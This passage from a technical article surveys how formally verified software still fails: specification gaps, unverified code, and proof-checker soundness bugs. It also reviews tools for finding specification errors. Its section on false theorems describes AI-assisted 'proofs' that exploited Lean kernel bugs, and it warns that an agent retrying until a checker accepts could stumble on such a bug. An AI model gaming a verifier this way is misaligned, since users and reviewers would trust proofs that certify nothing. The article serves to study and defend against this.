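    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1 (true). The version compiled by CompCert returned 0, the result of an unsigned comparison, which converts −1 to 4,294,967,295. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

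Two other bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but the description omitted that limit, so the proof still held when the compiler wrote −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the result.

The testers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert with random programs and found no bugs in its optimiser. The same random programs exposed optimiser bugs in every other compiler they tested. Because optimisers are complicated, this contrast is strong evidence for the proof.

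Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and two of its variants and likewise found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands the verified compiler's output and prints it as assembly text. In one variant, the printer wrote "and" where the compiler had chosen "nand", which gives the opposite result.

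They also found specification errors that had not yet caused any harm. Some of CompCert's instructions overwrite a register they use as scratch space, but the specification didn't mention this for several of them. CompCert never kept anything important in those registers, so its output was still correct. But a common optimisation leaves a function's return address in one of them. Adding it for two of the affected processor families would have made CompCert produce wrong code for some functions, even though every proof would still have succeeded.

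### Changing the program to find blind spots

Such an error stays hidden as long as the program is correct. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) describes a way to find these errors by breaking the program on purpose. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the verifier on the changed program against the original specification. If the changed program still passes, the specification allows both versions, and someone has to find out whether that was intended.

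Ji uses the project's ordinary tests as a referee, because different people usually write them from the same requirements:

| Result for a changed program that still verifies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It fails a test | The specification omits something that people wanted |
| It passes, and the tests exercise the changed line | The freedom is intended |
| It passes, but no test exercises the changed line | Unknown, so a person has to decide |

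The first trial was on the payment code of Diem, a digital currency project that began at Meta. Ji's software found 404 places to make a change and tried one random change at each. Sixteen of the changed programs still verified. Thirteen of these revealed omissions in the specification, which the project then fixed. In two others, the specification was meant to allow the change, and in the last, the change didn't affect the program's behavior. Failed tests identified eight of the 13 omissions, and a person had to confirm the other five.

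In one of the 13, the code adds 1 to an account's sequence number after each transaction. With the 1 changed to a 0, the program still verified, but a unit test failed. Without the increase, an attacker could submit an old payment order again and the account might pay twice. The fix was one more postcondition:

```
ensures sequence_number == old(sequence_number) + 1
```

These numbers give a rough value for *d*, the chance that a specification catches a wrong design. Excluding the three harmless changes, Diem's specification caught 388 of 401, or 97%. That figure covers only small random slips, not misreadings, and it may be too high, since the verifier can reject a changed loop merely because its loop invariants no longer match the code. In the chip benchmark AssertLLM2, Claude Sonnet 4.5's assertions caught 11.7% of the planted bugs. The comparison is loose because the designs and bugs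 differ, but the experts who specified Diem clearly did much better than that model did on chips.

The second trial was on s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Ji's software could change the code in 6,772 places, too many to try every combination, so it kept building on the changes that came closest to passing verification. In 72 hours it produced 348 changed programs that still verified. Ji examined 22 of them and confirmed 21 blind spots. Ji started with programs that failed tests, so the other 326 may well include a larger share of harmless changes.

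None of the specification gaps corresponded to a bug in the original program, so they matter mainly when someone rewrites the code, as AI agents repeatedly did with the compression program lean-zip.

### What the lean-zip theorem covered

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) credits lean-zip to Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, and to Claude Code, which worked on it in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. In plain notation, the main theorem in April was:

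```
for all data smaller than 1 GiB, at every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

(A version in slides from Lean (2026) replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.)

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a formally verified program. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent fuzz-test it. The agent found two bugs in about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

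The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the archive reader requested that much memory without checking that size against the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made the program crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. The largest *n* that a 64-bit computer can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to it wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more data than that space could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to then, so it also affected programs unrelated to compression.

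Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker can send any bytes, so ruling out the crash would have taken a separate requirement about malformed files. Extending the round-trip requirement to the archive reader would not have ruled it out.

The absence of memory errors is due in large part to the Lean language, which rules out many such errors in any program. The fuzz tests were designed mainly to detect crashes and memory faults, so the evidence that decompression returns the right data comes almost entirely from the proof.

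### False theorems that passed

A proof is only as reliable as its checker. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq (now Rocq), the proof assistant used to verify CompCert. They considered it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit such a bug without noticing and believe they had proved a statement that was actually false.

People using AI models have recently found several such bugs in Lean. In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find one in the kernel, the small core that checks proofs (Lean release notes, 2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

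Another bug, in Lean's kernel, was more serious. On 25 July, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It exploited the kernel bug, which Kiran Gopinathan reduced to a short proof of "false". Any statement follows from "false", so the kernel would have accepted a proof of anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. According to Lean's notes, the bug also got past comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. By September, adversarial testing with AI had uncovered three more kernel bugs, which Lean's developers also fixed.

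A false proof can also be accepted when the kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it. When the operation is used to extract one byte at an impossibly distant position in a text, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then use that contradiction to prove Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, that the compiled code is correct, which a careful reader could have noticed.

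The reports on these Lean bugs don't mention any verified program that was wrong because of them. But an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something could stumble on such a bug, just as other agents found gaps in specifications. Checking important proofs with a second, independent checker reduces this risk.

### A dispute over cryptographic code

Cryspen advertises parts of its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted 16 across six Cryspen projects. Some of these were in the verification itself, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, which are unproved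 assumptions that allow false conclusions.

Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that bugs have repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and interface code over the past decade, but maintains that large verified components have remained free of them. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. Part of the disagreement may be over whether to call code correct when it satisfies a wrong specification. Whatever it is called, such code puts users who were told that the library is "verified" at risk.

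### How far the cases generalise

Only two of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in specifications, but these audits probably undercount specification errors. The result therefore may not contradict the old view that specifications contain most of the errors. Bugs in unverified code tend to make a program crash or return wrong data, so testers notice them. Neither of the two specification bugs caused a visible fault, so somebody had to compare the specification with what users expect to find them.

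The audited systems are not a random sample. Auditors choose well-known projects and are more likely to publish when they find something, which makes verified software look worse than it is. But well-known projects also have unusually good specifications, and specialists spent months or years on those for CompCert, IronFleet, Diem and s2n. Only lean-zip was largely the work of a model, and it had a core Lean developer in charge and an unusually simple main requirement. The good record of proved code is therefore weak evidence about programs whose specifications a model wrote and nobody reviewed.

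## Trials of methods for finding specification errors

Software can search a specification for errors even when nobody has reviewed it. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran several such checks on the same set of model-written specifications. They had language models write a new specification and proof for each of 762 small Rust programs that already had a reference specification. Eighteen combinations of generation tool, model and prompt produced 13,716 files. Verus accepted 7,134 files, and Wang and colleagues checked the 7,081 of these that contained a function they could evaluate.

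The trial used three checks: a test for vacuity, a logical comparison with the reference, and a set of example inputs and outputs. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three. At least one check flagged another 53.5%, and the rest had checks that did not finish. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are old, so newer ones may well do better. The trial is more useful for showing what each check can and can't find than for its pass rate.

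### Specifications that rule nothing out

The vacuity test needs only the specification. Verus tries to prove that no input satisfies the precondition, or that every output satisfies the postcondition. A precondition of "x > 0 and x < 0" fails the test, and so does a postcondition of "the result is negative or it isn't". False alarms are rare, because the test flags a specification only when Verus finds a proof.

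The test flagged only 104 of the 7,081 files, but vacuity is much more common in other collections. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java programs that a verifier had accepted, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. One of the tools it tested, Houdini, predates language models. Houdini starts with a long list of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate in the study, 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks, but in 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

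A specification passes the vacuity test as soon as it rules out a single output. "The result is not 7" would pass.

### Comparing two specifications

If a reference exists, a verifier can find subtler errors. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ the reference ones. Verus tries to prove four implications:

| Implication | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | Too weak: the generated precondition excludes inputs that the reference allows |
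| Q ⇒ Q₀ | Too weak: the generated postcondition accepts outputs that the reference rejects |
| P ⇒ P₀ | Too strong: the generated precondition allows inputs that the reference excludes |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | Too strong: the generated postcondition rejects outputs that the reference accepts |

One task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition requires the result to be as short as the shortest list but does not require it to come from the collection, so it accepts [9] for the collection containing [1, 2] and [3]. The implication Q ⇒ Q₀ fails here and the other three hold, so the fault must be that the postcondition accepts too many results.

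This comparison was by far the most sensitive of the three checks. It flagged 3,765 files, including 1,666 of the 1,672 that failed on an example. However, a flag means only that a proof attempt failed, perhaps because the prover stopped without reaching a result. Of the files flagged by any check, 44.7% had firmer evidence against them, either a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity, while 55% had only failed proofs.

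Some flags also concern inputs that never arise, because Wang and colleagues compared postconditions on all inputs, including those that the preconditions exclude. Two specifications for finding the smallest number in an array can fail the comparison because they differ on the empty array, even if both exclude it. The true share of good specifications, measured against the references, is therefore probably higher than 42.3%.

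### Who checks the reference

In 1,599 of the flagged files, only the "too strong" implications failed, so the generated specification was at least as strong as the reference. The opposite pattern occurred in 599. The generated specifications may have been too strong, but the references may also have been too weak.

To find suspicious references, Wang and colleagues ran the vacuity test on the references themselves and looked for tasks where several models had independently written something stronger than the reference. These checks selected 61 of the 762 references. Two judges compared each one with its program and agreed on 57, and an expert then settled every label. The team marked 36 references as possibly defective. Twenty lacked a guarantee, seven contained a wrong condition, six were vacuous, and three concerned a property that Verus can't express.

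The 61 were chosen because they looked suspicious, so the rate of 36 out of 61 cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. But these 36 alone make up almost 5% of it.

One defective reference specification, for finding the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. According to a comment in the file, this requirement was lost when the specification was translated from the language Dafny. All 11 accepted specifications for this task, from five models, included the requirement and so failed the comparison with the reference. After Wang and colleagues added the requirement, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the reference. The other failed only because of the empty array.

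The judges compared each reference with its program, not with a description of the task. If the program's author misread the task and the reference matches the program, the judges would approve both. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since models may share a misreading. Someone who knows the task's purpose would have to check for that, and this review included no such person.

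### Testing a specification on examples

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed two measurements that replace the reference with a set of example inputs and their correct outputs. A specification is *correct* on the examples if it accepts all of them. Its *completeness* is the share of altered outputs that it rejects. The software generates up to five altered outputs for each example, for instance by dropping an element from a list or inserting a random one.

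Lahiri tests specifications that a computer can't execute by writing a stand-in program that returns an example's output, then running the verifier to check whether that program meets the specification.

Lahiri used this method to find the gap in the Dafny specification for shared elements, which experts had labelled "strong" although the empty list satisfies it. In one example, the inputs are [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], and the correct output is [4, 5]. The specification rejects the altered output [6] because 6 isn't in both inputs. But it accepts [4] and [5] as separate outputs, so its completeness score is 0.6. The fix is to require that a number be in the result if and only if it is in both inputs.

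The software could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels. It also exposed at least two more specifications that were labeled "strong" but were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a program that always returned an enormous number would satisfy it for ordinary lists.

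The altered outputs limit what this method can find. Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to contain the same items as the input but doesn't restrict their order. It would reject every output altered by dropping or inserting an item, so it would get a perfect score while accepting the unsorted output [3, 1, 2]. Lahiri later wrote that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

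### Which errors the examples missed

Wang and colleagues built a larger set of examples, with 4,716 right outputs, 4,028 wrong ones and 2,897 invalid inputs. These flagged 23.6% of the accepted files. Of the 4,749 files that passed every example, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference, compared with 46.8% of all accepted files.

To find out what the examples missed, Wang and colleagues took specifications that matched their references and made one change to each. They kept a change only if the original program still passed verification.

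| Planted change | Resulting fault | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition excludes more inputs | Too weak | 391 of 394 |
| The postcondition accepts more outputs | Too weak | 334 of 415 |
| The precondition allows more inputs | Too strong | 46 of 62 |
| The postcondition rejects more outputs | Too strong | 0 of 72 |

The result was zero because the right outputs in the examples all came from running the program. Suppose a search routine may return any position of the number k, and the program happens to return the leftmost one. If the specification demands the leftmost position, the program and all the example outputs still meet it. Only an example with a different right answer would show that the specification demands too much. Demanding too much is less dangerous than demanding too little, though it will cause trouble when somebody rewrites the program.

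Some of the other misses are avoidable. One task required N to be greater than 0 and the array to have length N. With the first condition deleted, the specification still rejected every invalid example, because each also had an array of the wrong length. Wang and colleagues recommend using invalid inputs that each break a different condition, and wrong outputs that each break a different guarantee.

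### Scoring a specification by breaking the program

*Mutation scoring* makes faulty copies of the program, rather than altering the output, and measures the share of copies that fail verification. Ji altered programs in this way to find gaps in the specifications of Diem and s2n.

Misu and colleagues show where such a score can mislead. Their example is a Java method that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a specification for it that amounts to this:

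```
precondition:  c is between 'A' and 'z'
postcondition: if c is between 'a' and 'z',
               then result is between 'A' and 'Z'
```

The postcondition is too weak, because it would let the method turn "q" into "R" and requires nothing for capital letters. The precondition also excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles perfectly well. Misu and colleagues scored this specification and some alternatives on 33 faulty copies of the method:

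| Specification | Mutation score |
|---|---|
| Empty (accepts every output) | 0.09 |
| The model's specification | 0.36 |
| The same, without the precondition | 0.39 |
| An exact postcondition for every case | 0.94 |

An empty specification can't detect anything, but it scores 0.09 rather than zero because the scoring counts every failed verification as a detection. The verifier also checks the program for other problems, such as numbers out of range, and it couldn't complete those checks on some of the faulty copies. The exact postcondition can't reach 1.0 because two of the copies counted as faulty behave just like the original.

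The score puts the four specifications in a sensible order. Across 55 specifications, it also correlated better with human ratings of completeness than Misu and colleagues' own measure did (rank correlation 0.72 against 0.45). But it doesn't locate the fault. Removing the bad precondition fixed one of the two errors and raised the score by only 0.03, and that gain came from another check that the verifier couldn't complete. For the 55 specifications, only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition rejecting a faulty program. The others were timeouts or unrelated failures.

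Faulty copies that pass every ordinary test are a further problem. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, discard them, assuming that they probably behave like the original. That is usually reasonable, but if the tests are incomplete, this also discards copies with faults that the tests miss and a good specification should catch.

### Four scores instead of one

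Spec-Harness is Misu and colleagues' alternative to a single mutation score. Like Lahiri's method, it checks the specification on concrete inputs and outputs, but it also tests the precondition. It reports separately how often the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and how often the postcondition accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. For each example, the verifier attempts two proofs, one that the specification accepts the example and one that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the example is excluded, so inconclusive results don't lower the score.

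Of the accepted Java specifications, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, but only 35.6% also rejected at least three quarters of the incorrect ones. Two doctoral students judged whether each of 100 specifications was adequate without seeing the scores, and their judgments matched this threshold for 67. Most disagreements involved specifications with a precondition that excluded valid inputs.

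Separate scores also tell an agent what to repair. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents a verifier, either alone or together with Spec-Harness, and evaluated the results on examples that the agents had never seen. The table gives the share of tasks for which two of the agents produced a specification that passed verification and met the threshold:

| Agent and benchmark | Verifier alone | With Spec-Harness |
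|---|---|---|
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% |
| Codex, FormalBench sample | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench sample | 23% | 28% |

The last gain could be due to chance, as could the third agent's smaller gains. Claude Code's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 74% on SpecGenBench and from 68% to 45% on the FormalBench sample, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and the agents had only ten tool calls per task. Judged by acceptance rate alone, the feedback would appear to have made Claude Code worse.

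Spec-Harness runs a program, assumed to be correct, to get the expected outputs. If that program keeps one copy of each duplicated item but the user wanted every copy removed, a specification that also keeps one copy will get a full score.

### Translating the specification back

People usually start with a sentence describing what they want, not with examples or a reference. The simplest way to use that sentence is to give it to a model with the specification and ask whether the two match. In the Verus-SpecGym experiment, a model used this way missed about a quarter of the faulty specifications, possibly because reading a description such as "sort a list" first biases the model toward interpreting the specification as one for sorting.

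Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tried to prevent this by dividing the work. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. Another model then compares the two English texts without seeing the specification. For example, a requirement asks for the front element of an array to be removed, and the specification contains this postcondition:

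```
a[0 .. a.Length - 1] == c
```

The range stops just before the last element, so the first model writes that c contains every element except the last. The second model compares this with "removes the front element" and reports the mismatch.

The test set has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification or theorem, in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Amster and colleagues made most of the unfaithful pairs by introducing errors into correct specifications. A judge could then do well by noticing which specifications look edited, so the team also rewrote about a thousand specifications without changing their meaning, for example by adding "and true", and kept the label "faithful".

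The trial compared claimcheck with a single model that saw both texts and had the same list of harmless rewrites. The average of claimcheck's success rates on faithful and unfaithful pairs was 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher in all four languages. Claimcheck missed 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points more of the unfaithful pairs when its translating model could see the requirement, which supports hiding the requirement from that model.

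An average of two success rates can hide a loss in the one that matters most for trust. The last column here applies the earlier formula for passed checks to the study's results for two of the languages:

| | Faithful pairs approved | Unfaithful pairs rejected | An approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single model | 85.6% | 92.3% | 11 |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 91.7% | 94.5% | 17 |
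| Lean, single model | 70.5% | 95.9% | 17 |
| Lean, claimcheck | 87.4% | 88.4% | 7.5 |

For Dafny, claimcheck is better than the single model in every respect. For Lean, it raises far fewer false alarms, but its approval is less than half as informative as the single model's. Many of the Lean errors were small, such as a changed number or a strict inequality made non-strict, and a translator may lose such details when translating back into English.

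The advantage also depends on the judge. In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, claimcheck improved the scores of weaker judges by up to 27 points, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well when given the list in a single call. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements where the round trip did clearly worse than a direct judgement. Current evidence therefore favours a strong judge over any particular arrangement of weaker ones.

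Both arrangements assume that the requirement is correct. The collection that supplied the Dafny pairs includes 60 in which the requirement and the specification had been weakened together. Amster and colleagues left those out because the two sides often still agree. A round trip can't detect an omission in the requirement. The corridor rule, for example, doesn't mention cabinets, so a faithful translation of it won't mention them either.

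Translating Lean text back into English may also fail to expose a term with an unexpected formal definition, such as Lean's "inverse" of a matrix, because the model doing the translation would probably just write "closed under inverses".

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Anthropic's December 2026 study of logic bugs is relevant to missing requirements because these bugs break rules that developers took for granted. It tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, both on known bugs and in a search for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best.

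This result is encouraging because it means models can detect some violations of a rule they were not given. Models are trained on a great deal of software and learn what people generally expect of it. A password checker that accepts the empty password would look wrong to almost any programmer, whether or not a specification forbids it. The result also suggests that teams can start by simply asking a model to look for such bugs before building anything elaborate.

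Models can also write down some of these expectations. Lahiri reports a test on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, in which postconditions that models wrote from natural-language descriptions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool for inferring rules from program runs had missed. The postconditions still missed most of the bugs, although this result is from early 2026 or before, and newer models may catch more.

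General knowledge helps most with rules that apply to nearly all software. A model can't infer from it whether a particular user wants repeated numbers kept or dropped, or whether a fire authority would accept a motorised partition.

### What has to come from outside

Suppose that a user asks for duplicates to be removed and wants [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 3, 4]. A model writes a specification that keeps one copy of each number. Whether a method catches this depends on what somebody supplies along with the specification:

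| Method | What it needs | When it catches the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity test | Nothing | Never |
| Comparison with a reference | A second specification | If its author read the request as the user did |
| Examples | Inputs with right outputs | If one has repeated numbers and the output the user wants |
| Mutation scoring | A program assumed to be right | If that program drops repeated numbers, because it then fails verification |
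| Round trip | The request in plain language | If the request makes clear which reading it means |
| Questions to the user, as in TiCoder | A few minutes of the user's time | If a question includes a list with repeated numbers |

The vacuity test is the only method that needs no outside information, and the only one that could never help here. Every other method works only if it gets the user's interpretation of the specification from a person, either directly or through something that person wrote.

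In Lahiri's trial, GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each repeated element, but the task was to remove every copy. The examples exposed the error because whoever wrote the task had supplied the intended outputs. Examples can also be wrong, however, and in the same collection one test had the cube of 5 miscopied as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed it.
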